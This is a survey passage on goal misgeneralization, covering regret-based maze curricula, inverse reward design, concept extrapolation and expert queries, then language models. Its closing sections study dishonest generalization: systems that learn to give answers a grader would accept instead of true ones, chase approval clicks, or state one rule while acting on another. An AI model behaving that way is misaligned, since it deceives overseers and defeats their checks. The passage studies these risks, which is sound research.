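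Adding map layers to make the proxy, the dish, more prominent made domain randomization fail more often but barely affected regret-based training. The adversary kept finding levels that separated the cheese from the dish, however many layers were added.

These methods need more computation. For every batch of mazes used to train the mouse, both algorithms run about two more batches just to maintain the buffer. A run took about 80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese gridworlds, and about 110 instead of 60 in Keys and Chests. The extra experience doesn't explain all of their advantage, since training much longer with domain randomization in Cheese on a Dish did not close the gap at the lowest values of α.

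The experiments were also small, and their conditions favored the methods. The mouse saw the whole 13-by-13 map, the reward was correct in every maze, and the generator could produce thousands of mazes per second. None of these conditions is guaranteed in a more realistic task.

### Why estimated regret failed in Keys and Chests

Keys and Chests was the exception. With estimated regret, the adversary did not raise the share of distinguishing levels there, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

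A mouse seldom opens all three chests in a distinguishing level quickly by chance, so its best return so far stays well below the best possible return. In an invented example, a mouse averages a return of 1.0 in each of two levels where 2.8 is possible. Its luckiest attempt earns 2.7 in the level with ten chests but only 1.3 in the level with three. Subtracting the average from the best return so far gives regret estimates of 1.7 and 0.3, although the exact regret is 1.8 in both levels. The buffer therefore keeps the ten-chest level and discards the three-chest level, which would have taught the mouse to stop collecting keys.

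ACCEL made this worse by filling the buffer with edited copies of the misleading levels. Domain randomization doesn't estimate regret, so it at least trained on distinguishing levels at their original rate. ACCEL succeeded in the same gridworld when it used exact regret, which is strong evidence that the regret estimate caused the failure.

### What the edits can reach

When α was zero, ordinary edits could not help, because they never moved the cheese out of the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then compared four versions of ACCEL that differed in how they edited the levels. In Cheese in the Corner, they worked like this:

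| Version | What an edit does to the cheese | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Leaves it where it is | Strong when α is positive |
| Constant | Moves it to a random square with probability α, otherwise to the corner | Weaker than identity |
| Binomial | Leaves it in place about 35% of the time, otherwise acts like constant | Between the other two |
| Unrestricted | Always moves it to a random square | Works even when α is zero |

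The constant version can create new distinguishing levels, but it is bad at copying them. When α is small, nearly every edited copy of a maze with displaced cheese has the cheese back in the corner. The identity version cannot create a distinguishing level from an ordinary one, but it can make many more from one it already has. The identity version was more useful when distinguishing levels were rare but available.

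The result for α = 0 is encouraging because a designer can build a useful editor without knowing the proxy. The original ACCEL experiments already moved the goal around the maze, simply to make the mazes more varied. But the unrestricted edits worked because they could change the position of the cheese. If a designer assumed that the cheese belonged in the corner and did not make its position editable, the adversary could not find mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

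### Cheese near the corner and blind spots

The regret-based methods also had some success in the runs where training confined displaced cheese to a region around the corner. Domain randomization always did badly in these runs. The regret-based methods again trained on levels with displaced cheese more often than those levels occurred in the training mix, and in some cases this was enough for the mouse to seek cheese across the whole maze. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because most of the test mazes were outside the set that the adversary could search.

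A policy can have a high average return and still fail in some situations. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, more advanced methods generally left fewer cheese positions where the mouse failed, but some mice trained on regret still had them. If a mouse always fails at one position out of 122, its average return falls by less than 1%, but its worst-case regret is close to 1, far above what the theorem requires. The test covered only one training run per setting, so it doesn't show whether the mouse would fail at the same positions in another run.

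### Training on the worst return

Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced regret with low return in runs of robust replay and two versions of ACCEL. This filled the buffers with unsolvable mazes, and the runs failed in Keys and Chests as well as in Cheese in the Corner.

In Cheese in the Corner, the share of unsolvable mazes in the buffer fell from about 80% to about 50% when every fresh maze came from the distinguishing generator. (The paper's text gives the lower figure for α = 0 but says that the share fell as α rose, so it must mean α = 1.) The decrease makes sense because walls block off cheese in the corner more easily than cheese in the middle. Even 50% is far above the roughly 7% of this generator's mazes that are unsolvable. The regret-based adversaries, by contrast, quickly removed unsolvable mazes from their buffers.

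### Better estimates and learnability

Poor regret estimates are a wider problem. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined the two estimates that most replay methods use. Both depend on the critic's predictions of future reward:

- *Maximum Monte Carlo* subtracts the critic's predictions from the best return so far.
- *Positive value loss* averages the moments in an episode when things went better than the critic predicted.

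Rutherford and colleagues scored 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task and found that neither estimate reliably picked out the levels the agent could solve only some of the time. Maximum Monte Carlo even tended to rise slightly with the agent's success rate, so training often returned to levels the agent had already mastered. They suspect that the critic is inaccurate because the robot sees only part of its surroundings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this source of error by using the mouse's actual average return instead of the critic's prediction, but still relied on the best return so far.

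Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing levels by *learnability* instead. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the learnability of the level is:

p × (1 − p)

A level's learnability is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from multiplied by the room for improvement. An algorithm based on this score tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability and mixes them with random levels for training. Agents trained this way did better on their own worst solvable levels than agents trained with replay or ACCEL did on theirs.

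Learnability has the same difficulty with a mouse that never gets the displaced cheese. If cheese is worth 1 however long the mouse takes, the scores compare as follows:

| Maze | Exact regret | Best so far minus current | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese unreachable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese reachable, never reached | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reached in 1% of attempts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Reached in 50% of attempts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
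| Always reached | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only exact regret identifies the maze in the second row. Learnability also gives little priority to the third row, where the mouse succeeds just often enough to show that pursuing another goal would earn reward. In learnability's defense, a mouse that never reaches the cheese gets no reward to learn from, however the maze is scored. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied whether learnability reduces goal misgeneralization, and they think it might if it leads to enough training on distinguishing levels.

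Rutherford and colleagues also tested a nearly exact form of regret by restricting training to solvable levels and scoring each one by how often the agent failed. In the single-robot version of the task, this did as well as learnability. When they allowed unsolvable levels, it did badly because those levels got the highest scores. As in Keys and Chests, regret worked as a training signal when the method could measure it.

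*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* introduces *maximised negative advantage*, a regret estimate that doesn't require a high return on the level. It identifies moments when the critic predicted more reward than the agent went on to collect. In mazes where a locked door occasionally blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key, replay did much better with this estimate than with the two older ones, and learnability also did poorly. These mazes resemble distinguishing levels in that the agent can ignore the key in most of them without losing reward.

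A corner-seeking mouse might get a high score on this measure if its critic predicts cheese in the corner and the corner is empty. But the critic can also predict reward in unsolvable levels, so the method sets the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This safeguard would throw out exactly the mazes where the mouse always runs to the corner. The same paper's level generator, which builds a maze while the agent explores it, did best in the larger mazes but took about four times as long to train as replay. It also relies on the agent seeing only part of the maze at a time.

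Other work refines the regret estimates or applies them in new settings. *TRACED* (2025) adds the error in predicting the next state to positive value loss. Monette and colleagues extend learnability to tasks with more outcomes than success and failure. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses regret to choose reasoning problems for language models, but its estimate is again zero for a problem with no successful attempt. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compares PAIRED, replay, ACCEL and learnability on simulated four-legged robots.

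This research tests whether agents can solve unfamiliar levels. None of it appears to have tested which goal an agent pursues when a proxy and the intended goal require different behavior, so the results from the three gridworlds remain the main evidence that regret-based training helps with goal misgeneralization.

### Generating new kinds of levels

Newer methods also enlarge the set of levels that an adversary can search. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) generates environments as program code and selects them by learnability. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies, which compete with each other. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies level replay inside a *world model*, a network that simulates the environment. A method that can write code for any maze could put the cheese somewhere the designer never considered,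 creating distinguishing levels where there were none.

Generated levels also need a way to score success. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) generates tasks together with levels. Choosing the two independently made only 2.7% of the combinations solvable, while choosing each task to suit its level made 83.4% solvable. Even when a task is solvable, its reward must express the intended goal. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), some systems now generate the success criteria too, or estimate rewards from screenshots. If such a system had learned from mazes with cheese in the corner, it could reward a mouse for reaching an empty corner.

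## What can be done when no available level separates the goals?

Regret-based training needs mazes with the cheese outside the corner, and a reward that is correct in them. If no such maze is available, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest looking at methods that involve asking an expert. If the reward is unreliable in rare levels, they suggest methods that treat the intended goal as uncertain there. The impossibility lemma implies that the training rewards alone can't rule out a corner-seeking mouse, so any remedy needs other information. This could be an assumption about how designers choose rewards, unlabeled observations of the new mazes, an expert's help during deployment, or a description of the goal in words.

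### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations they had in mind when writing it, not as a definition of what they want everywhere. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target across grass and dirt. The designer never thinks of lava, so the reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive through lava.

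Their method assigns a probability to each goal the designer might have intended. It assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good behavior in the training environment, as judged by the intended goal. The probability of a candidate goal w, given the written reward w̃, is then:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The vector w lists the goal's weight on each feature of an episode, and φ̃ lists the average features of the behavior that w̃ produces in training. P(w) is the goal's prior probability, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the reward functions the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) keeps a goal from seeming likely merely because any reward function would have satisfied it.

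For the mouse, let the two features be reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. The designer rewards only cheese, but in training the mouse always reaches both at once, so φ̃ = (1, 1). Suppose there are three candidate goals, all equally likely beforehand, the designer could have written any of them as the reward, and β is 3. If the mouse pursues each reward perfectly, the result is:

| Candidate goal | w | exp(β w·φ̃) | Z(w) | Probability |
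|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | (1, 0) | 20.1 | 41.2 | 48% |
| Reach the corner | (0, 1) | 20.1 | 41.2 | 48% |
| Avoid the cheese | (−1, 0) | 0.05 | 1.1 | 4% |

The designer's reward function rewards only cheese, yet the corner is just as likely to be the intended goal, because a reward for the corner would have produced the same behavior in training. More mazes of the same kind don't make either goal more likely than the other. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines reward functions that a designer writes separately for several environments. A second maze with cheese in the corner would cut the third candidate's probability to 0.4% but leave cheese and the corner equally likely.

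Since the method doesn't identify the right goal, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot sample goals according to their probabilities and choose the path that does best under the least favorable one. Suppose the only sampled goals are reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and the cheese is no longer in the corner. A path that reaches only one has no value under the other goal, so the mouse should visit the corner and then the cheese. However, in their experiments the robot did better when it picked the least favorable goal separately at each step. Under that rule, the mouse has no reason to move, because no single square is valuable under both goals.

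In their gridworld tests, the training maps had no lava, and about 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. In another test, two sensors always agreed during training but gave conflicting readings on lava. The cautious robot went to a target on which both agreed. It also avoided lava when it saw only 50 numbers per square instead of terrain labels, though it did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier.

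This caution makes the robot avoid good surprises too, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The method also fails if the intended goal is not among the candidates, and their version considers only goals that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops that restriction and requires only a prior over rewards and a feasible way to update it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still uses the basic idea, modeling the designer's true reward as an unknown random variable and the written reward as an approximation of it.

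Inverse reward design is better suited to an unreliable reward than to goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, where the reward is correct. If rewarding cheese is right everywhere, a planner that optimizes the reward as written will fetch the cheese, and one that treats it as uncertain discards correct information. The method also doesn't stop a network trained directly on that reward from learning to seek the corner.

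### Acting well under uncertainty

An agent can also be uncertain about how the environment works. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never seen. It can read a map, which always shows the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so ordinary training favors the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would have been better.

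The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot's limited training leaves it uncertain how to read new maps. Ghosh and colleagues model this as an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable decision process in which the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. We start with a prior over possible environments and update it on the training levels. Each episode takes place in an environment drawn from the updated distribution.

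Suppose the mouse's training leaves it with even odds that cheese pays or that the corner pays. In a new maze, the cheese is six steps away and the corner is ten steps away in the opposite direction. The episode continues until the mouse gets a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. Its options are:

| Plan | Return if cheese pays | Return if the corner pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese only | 0.59 | 0 | 0.30 |
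| Corner only | 0 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Cheese, then corner | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Corner, then cheese | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

The best plan is to try the nearer place first, then the other if the first gives no reward. To follow this plan, the mouse must remember where it has been and find out during the episode whether it has succeeded. Ordinary training gives it little reason to learn to do this, because the first attempt always works in the training levels. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game in which an agent guesses the label of an image and loses a point for each wrong guess. On new images, an agent trained with a standard algorithm kept repeating its first wrong guess and did worse than a version that ruled out labels it had already tried.

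"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult" proves that a policy's average return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in deployment, provided the true environment was drawn from the prior. Any information beyond what the training levels provide therefore comes from the prior. If the prior rules out environments where only reaching the cheese is rewarded, the best policy may still be to run to the corner.

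Exact priors over complex environments are impractical, so the LEEP algorithm trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four favors. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth.

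These tests measured ability, since the new levels came from the same distribution as the training levels. LEEP would have trouble with the corner maze. If the cheese is in the corner in every training level, it is also there in every sample of those levels, so all four policies can learn to run to the corner and never disagree.

### Learning several goals from unlabeled levels

We can use observations of the new mazes, even without rewards, to make policies or goals disagree. The idea comes from image classification, where a misleading rule can also fit the training data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the *spurious ratio* as the share of examples for which such a rule gives the correct label. A ratio of 1 is a *complete spurious correlation*, which corresponds to α = 0 in the maze.

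Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use the example of training images that show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could go by the animal or by the background. Their method, DivDis, works in two stages:

1. It trains a network with several outputs, called heads. Each head must label the training images correctly, but their predictions on unlabeled new images should be statistically independent.
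2. It finds the new images on which the heads disagree most, asks for the correct labels of a few, and keeps the most accurate head.

A single label for a cow in the desert can be enough to tell the head that classifies by animal from the head that classifies by background. In experiments with complete correlations, DivDis with four labels did better than two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128 labels.

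DivDis measures dependence between heads by mutual information, which is zero when one head's answers carry no information about the other's. Rewarding disagreement instead would not work, because a head could give the opposite of another head's answers while relying on the same feature. But requiring independence can be too strict. Suppose the correct rule and the misleading one each answer "cow" for half of the new images. If they agree on half of the images, their mutual information is zero. If they agree on 90%, it is about 0.53 bits, so DivDis penalizes the heads for learning these two rules, even though it should find both.

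Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *CoinRun*, using an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). After the usual CoinRun training, the agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and received no reward. It saved images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

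A person then looked at two images, one typical of each function's high scores, and picked the right one. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two functions. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
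|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with the human choice | 71.70% |

The first row shows that more than half the coins can be collected by accident. Standard training adds only 3.63 percentage points to that rate, while ACE adds 16.20. Some of the difference could come from practice in the new levels, which only the ACE agent got. But in one level, the ACE agent went back for a coin while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. That behavior is better evidence than the scores that the ACE agent's goal had changed.

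ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels, although the paper's title describes it as a solution to goal misgeneralization. No agent in the comparison was trained on the true reward in the new levels, so we can't tell how many of those misses were avoidable. Armstrong and colleagues write that ACE uses no new reward information. This is true of the prudent version, but the best result used one bit of reward information, the person's choice between the images. The algorithm was also proprietary, and the paper omits the details other researchers would need to reproduce it.

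Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, continue this work on deep networks in general. They argue that the training data cannot determine the correct generalization when a correlation is complete, so they train a set of concepts instead of one.

All these methods need unlabeled data that separates the two goals. If the mouse explores 50 new mazes and the cheese is in the corner in all of them, the images don't separate the goals. The hypotheses may then differ over something irrelevant, such as the color of the walls, and the person would have no correct option to choose.

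### Asking an expert

A designer who can't see the new mazes in advance may still be able to have an expert on hand to help the mouse in them. The mouse then has to decide when to ask for help. Trinh and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, using a second agent trained on randomly placed coins as the expert. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next move.

Five of their rules used the agent's confidence in its actions. For one of these, they recorded the probability of the agent's most probable action at every step in ordinary levels. If they set the threshold at the 20th percentile of those values, the agent asked for help in a new level whenever the probability of its top action fell below that threshold. They compared the rules at equal rates of asking for help over 1,000 levels, without assigning a penalty for using the expert's time.

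All five rules helped the agent get more coins than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help. However, it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. When the threshold was set at a given percentile, the agent asked in almost exactly that percentage of steps in the new levels. It was therefore unsure about as often as in training, even though the coin had moved. The main danger of asking for help only in unfamiliar situations is that an agent that ignores the coin can run past it with full confidence.

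Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns a compact region containing the training observations and flags anything far from its center. It did slightly better than the confidence rules when given the screen image and clearly better when given the agent's internal features. Asking the expert for help at random did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the confidence rules. Random requests probably helped because they came throughout the level, so the expert could step in before the agent passed the coin.

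Asking the expert for help at better times could make a large difference. Trinh and colleagues trained handover policies on the new levels, and with these policies the agent and the expert together did better than the expert alone. This training isn't possible without access to those levels, but the result shows that the rule for asking, rather than the expert, was limiting performance.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They also subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward at every step the expert controlled. At the highest penalty, an agent that always relied on the expert earned about zero. Among 23 methods, none was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random with a well-chosen probability again did surprisingly well. In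 10 of the 19 environments, policies trained directly on the test conditions did substantially better than the usual methods.

Choosing a rule before deployment is hard because neither the expert nor the new levels are available yet. Danesh and colleagues simulate both using the training levels. The trained agent stands in for the expert, and a weaker copy, trained on fewer levels, stands in for the agent that needs help. This predicted real performance well in most of their environments. But if the mouse has learned the wrong goal, the simulated expert has the same goal and would also run to the corner, so the simulation could show when the mouse gets lost but not when it pursues the wrong goal. Their version of CoinRun also changed the difficulty of the levels, not the coin's position, so the 2024 experiment is more direct evidence on goals.

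An agent with several hypotheses about its goal could ask for guidance when they imply different actions. The cheese and corner hypotheses imply the same moves until the cheese is placed elsewhere. They then conflict at the first fork, even if the agent would be certain of its move under either one. DivDis already uses disagreement between hypotheses to choose which images to have labeled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to using their method. But a mouse that has learned only one goal can't decide when to ask this way, because it has no conflict to detect.

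### Describing the goal in words

A designer could also tell the mouse to "go to the cheese". Starace's master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), explores this approach with agents that follow instructions such as "go to the key". Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe it as an attempt to shift the agent's inductive bias toward the intended goal. The instruction adds information if the system has already learned what "cheese" means from text or captioned images, where cheese appears in many places besides corners.

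An instruction is not enough if the agent can ignore it. In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate expert play in CoinRun and two of the 2022 mazes. One agent received the sentence "The goal is to collect the coin" along with the screen image, but it still often ran past coins in new positions. The sentence was the same in every training episode, so the agent could match the expert without using it.

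Kim and colleagues therefore used the words to produce a signal that changes as the agent moves. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, scores how well the current screen fits the instruction. The agent learns which actions the expert took at different levels of this score, and in new levels it acts to reach a high total. They also adapted CLIP to the games using the expert's play. In two tests with new instructions, the agents' success rates as a percentage of an expert's were:

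| Test | Instruction given as text | CLIP score | Adapted CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun with a blue gem in place of the coin | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Maze with a red diagonal line, a red straight line and a yellow gem | 21% | 33% | 38% |

The method improves on plain instructions, but it doesn't solve the problem. In the ordinary cheese maze, the agent with the adapted score reached only 36% of the expert's success rate when the cheese was in a random place, compared with 75% in training levels. It reached 72% in CoinRun, but many coins there can be collected by accident.

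It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from the meaning of the words. Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a smaller network trained only on the games. In the two mazes, scores on the training levels fell by 57 and 42 percentage points, but scores on the new levels fell by only 3 to 4. In CoinRun, scores fell by 13 points on the training levels and 10 on the new ones. CLIP's earlier training therefore seems to have mattered more for learning the mazes than for choosing the right goal in new ones.

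Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, use a language model to examine the agent's policy during training and suggest situations in which the policy might fail. The agent then acts in those situations, and the researchers train a new reward function on the language model's preferences about its behavior. This could help a designer who hasn't thought of moving the cheese, or whose reward can't be trusted once the cheese has moved. But someone must still be able to build the situations, and the language model's preferences may not match what the designer wants.

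Written instructions, like rewards, can fail to separate the goals. In a 2025 talk, *Building Better Rules and Finding Shallow Alignment in AI Agents*, Peter Henderson discussed how to check written rules for ambiguities before using them to guide agents. In the 2022 color-and-shape maze, the instruction "go to the yellow line" would be as ambiguous as the reward. The instruction Kim and colleagues used there, "Navigate a maze to collect the line", removes the ambiguity, but they could write it only because they already knew that color and shape would no longer coincide.

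## Does the same ambiguity arise when language models are trained?

A *language model* is a network that learns to continue text, first from a very large collection of writing (*pretraining*) and then through narrower training for particular uses. Most of the terms from the maze carry over. A level becomes a prompt or a task, and the policy gives the probability of each possible reply. The reward becomes the judgment of a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. It is often more natural to speak of dispositions, such as agreeing with the user or checking the user's work, than of goals. A task is non-distinguishing if two dispositions earn the same score on it.

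Much of this training uses examples instead of rewards. *Fine-tuning* on examples makes the network more likely to give certain replies to certain prompts. Two dispositions fit the training equally well if they would produce the same replies to those prompts.

### A needless question

Shah and colleagues found a small example of this ambiguity in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They wrote a prompt containing ten short dialogues in which a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as j + o − 6. Every expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for the value of each before giving the answer. All ten dialogues fit both the rule "ask for whatever you need to know" and the rule "always ask something before answering."

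They then gave Gopher expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. It generalized correctly to one and three unknowns, so it had not simply memorized a pattern of asking two questions. But it still asked a question when the expression had no unknowns. Told to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and after the user answered "6", it correctly gave 8.

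The prompt also stated that the computer handles zero or more unknowns and gives the value once it knows all the variables. The examples influenced Gopher more than this explanation did, much as Kim and colleagues' CoinRun agents ran past coins despite an instruction to collect them. Gopher's parameters never changed during the experiment, so the ambiguity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. But Gopher is several generations old, and we can infer little about current models from this particular mistake.

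Another of their examples is harder to classify. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless, but it still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If nearly all its training questions were innocent, "give an informative answer" would have earned the same approval as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm", and the advice would be a case of goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the graders who compared the answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful advice, in which case the reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the graders disagreed with each other. To settle the question, we would need to know how the graders would have scored a polite refusal, whereas in the maze we can look up the reward for an empty corner.

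### Honest answers and answers a grader would accept

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable AI system to report what it believes, even about facts that the people asking cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* illustrates it with a system that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels every training example correctly. The system can then get a perfect score either by predicting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. These policies differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

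The paper distinguishes two properties of an answer. Let Y be the fact in question, here whether the code is correct, and let D be the system's answer. The answer is *truthful* if D = Y. It is *honest* if D is the value that the system itself considers most probable, given what it observes:

P_A(Y = D | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y | observations), for every possible value y

P_A is the probability under the system's own model of the world. A system counts as honest only if all its answers are honest in every distribution of situations.

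A football referee can make a call that is honest but not truthful. One referee might rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeat one of their rare mistakes. Another, whose model of the world is wrong, might believe that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrule a correct report. The paper proves that, in suitable environments, the honest policies of a sufficiently capable system are exactly its truthful ones when its observations settle the question.

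A grader who tries to train for honesty by rewarding true answers can only reward what they believe to be true. If E is the answer the grader considers correct, the training reward is 1 when D = E and 0 otherwise. The paper uses the term *evaluation simulator* for a system that always gives the answer the grader would accept.

A grader's mistake is *learnable* if, given what the system observes, the grader's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The paper proves that if the grader makes learnable mistakes in training, every system that is optimal in training is dishonest.

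Suppose the system always recognizes a certain kind of bug, and the engineer overlooks it 80% of the time. Calling such code correct earns an average reward of 0.8, and calling it incorrect earns 0.2, so the optimal system calls the code correct even though it knows the code is broken. If the engineer overlooked the bug only 30% of the time, the honest answer would earn more, with an average of 0.7. On yes-or-no questions, honesty can therefore remain optimal even if the grader makes many mistakes, provided that the grader isn't wrong more than half the time on any kind of case the system can recognize. If the grader is wrong that often on some recognizable kind of case, the reward favors false answers, and the problem is a misspecified reward rather than goal misgeneralization.

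The other theorem assumes that the grader is always right during training but would be wrong on some other distribution. If the training method may return any system that is optimal in training, it may return an evaluation simulator. The proof applies the earlier lemma about environments ambiguous between two goals. The intended goal is to give the answer most likely to be true, and the proxy is to match the grader. The same answers achieve both goals in training, but the two goals require opposite answers on code that fools the engineer.

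Shah and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a system writes changes to software and people approve the good ones. The system might learn the goal of writing useful changes or the goal of getting people to click the approval button. As long as writing useful changes is the best way to get approval, its behavior is consistent with either goal.

### Why harder questions may not help

Adding mazes with the cheese outside the corner helped because the reward was still correct in them. But a question separates honesty from matching the grader only if the grader gets it wrong. Adding such questions to the training would reward matching the grader instead of honesty. If the model could learn to predict the grader's mistakes, dishonesty would become the optimal policy rather than just a possible result of training.

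Choosing questions by regret would have the same flaw. If we calculate regret from the grader's verdicts, it is zero on every question for an evaluation simulator but positive for an honest system wherever the grader is wrong. The search would therefore select exactly the questions on which training penalizes honest answers.

It would help if the engineer graded the code by running it on many inputs instead of just reading it. Hidden facts can also become visible later. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. But *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* predicts that some facts of interest will always be beyond direct observation.

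The theorems assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, so they don't cover systems whose concepts differ from ours. They also assume that the system is right about what it directly observes and that each question asks for the value of one variable. The theorem about learnable mistakes also relies on a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that any system adapting optimally to every change in its environment must have learned how that environment works. That result holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the distribution and the answer affects nothing except the reward, but no real language model is optimal in this sense.

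The theorem about a perfect grader requires fewer assumptions but has a weaker conclusion. Like the lemma, it shows what training may produce, but not how likely that result is. A preference for simplicity could favor either policy. Predicting the engineer arguably requires a model of the engineer as well as the code, which would make honesty simpler, but an engineer's rules of thumb could be easier to learn than the full truth about a program. The theorem also covers only training that depends on the system's behavior, so it might not apply to a method that used evidence from inside the network.

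### Two motives for the same choice

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most like the cheese maze. In an invented world, a language model assigns crews to trading voyages. It could choose the cheapest crew, or follow a charter that selects crews by skill, specialty and recent workload and never mentions price. A program generates the cases, so it can set the prices to make the two motives lead to the same crew or to different ones.

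The researchers fine-tuned the models on 8,192 cases in which both motives pick the same crew. In one case, only one of five crews has the skill the voyage requires, and that crew is also the cheapest. This case is equivalent to a maze with the cheese in the corner.

Before fine-tuning, the models had gone through *midtraining*, an extra stage of training on ordinary-looking documents. Some models read about dispatchers who follow the charter, others read about dispatchers who maximize profit, and a control group read unrelated text. The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the cases, or 2%, replaced by ones in which the motives conflict and the example favors one of them. They then tested each model on 3,000 decisions where the motives conflict. For GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, after 190 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of midtraining,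 the share of decisions that followed the charter was:

| Midtraining documents | All cases ambiguous | 2% favor the charter | 2% favor profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 92% | 13% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 77% | 5% |
| Profit | 5% | 38% | 0% |

In the first column of results, training on the same 8,192 ambiguous examples produced either a model that nearly always followed the charter or one that almost never did, depending on what the model had read before this training.

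The other columns show that a few distinguishing cases can have a large effect. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training still failed after about 16,000 mazes with displaced cheese. Here, 164 cases were enough to turn a model that followed the charter into one that mostly chose the cheapest crew. The comparison is loose, because each fine-tuning example shows the model the right choice, while a mouse has to reach the displaced cheese by chance before it can learn from it.

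The effect was also weaker in one direction. In Baines and colleagues' detailed results, the model that had read about profit still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's choice (46% to 38%) after seeing the charter examples, although they write that the 2% reversed the models' preferences both ways.

The effect of the documents also depended on model size. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model tested, chose the cheapest crew about 80% of the time regardless of which documents it was trained on. Training the 12-billion-parameter version on 50 million tokens about the charter raised the share of charter choices to 65%, compared with 22% in the control group.

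The training method also mattered. The researchers trained a newer Gemma model on the ambiguous cases using reinforcement learning instead of examples. When the models answered without first reasoning in writing, the charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points, and the models mostly chose the cheapest crew. In a version that reasoned in writing first, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

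Asking the models about their motives would have been misleading. After training on the 2% of profit examples, the model given the charter still stated the charter's rules and favored rules over profit in conversation, about as often as the model trained only on ambiguous cases. The two models differed only when they had to choose crews.

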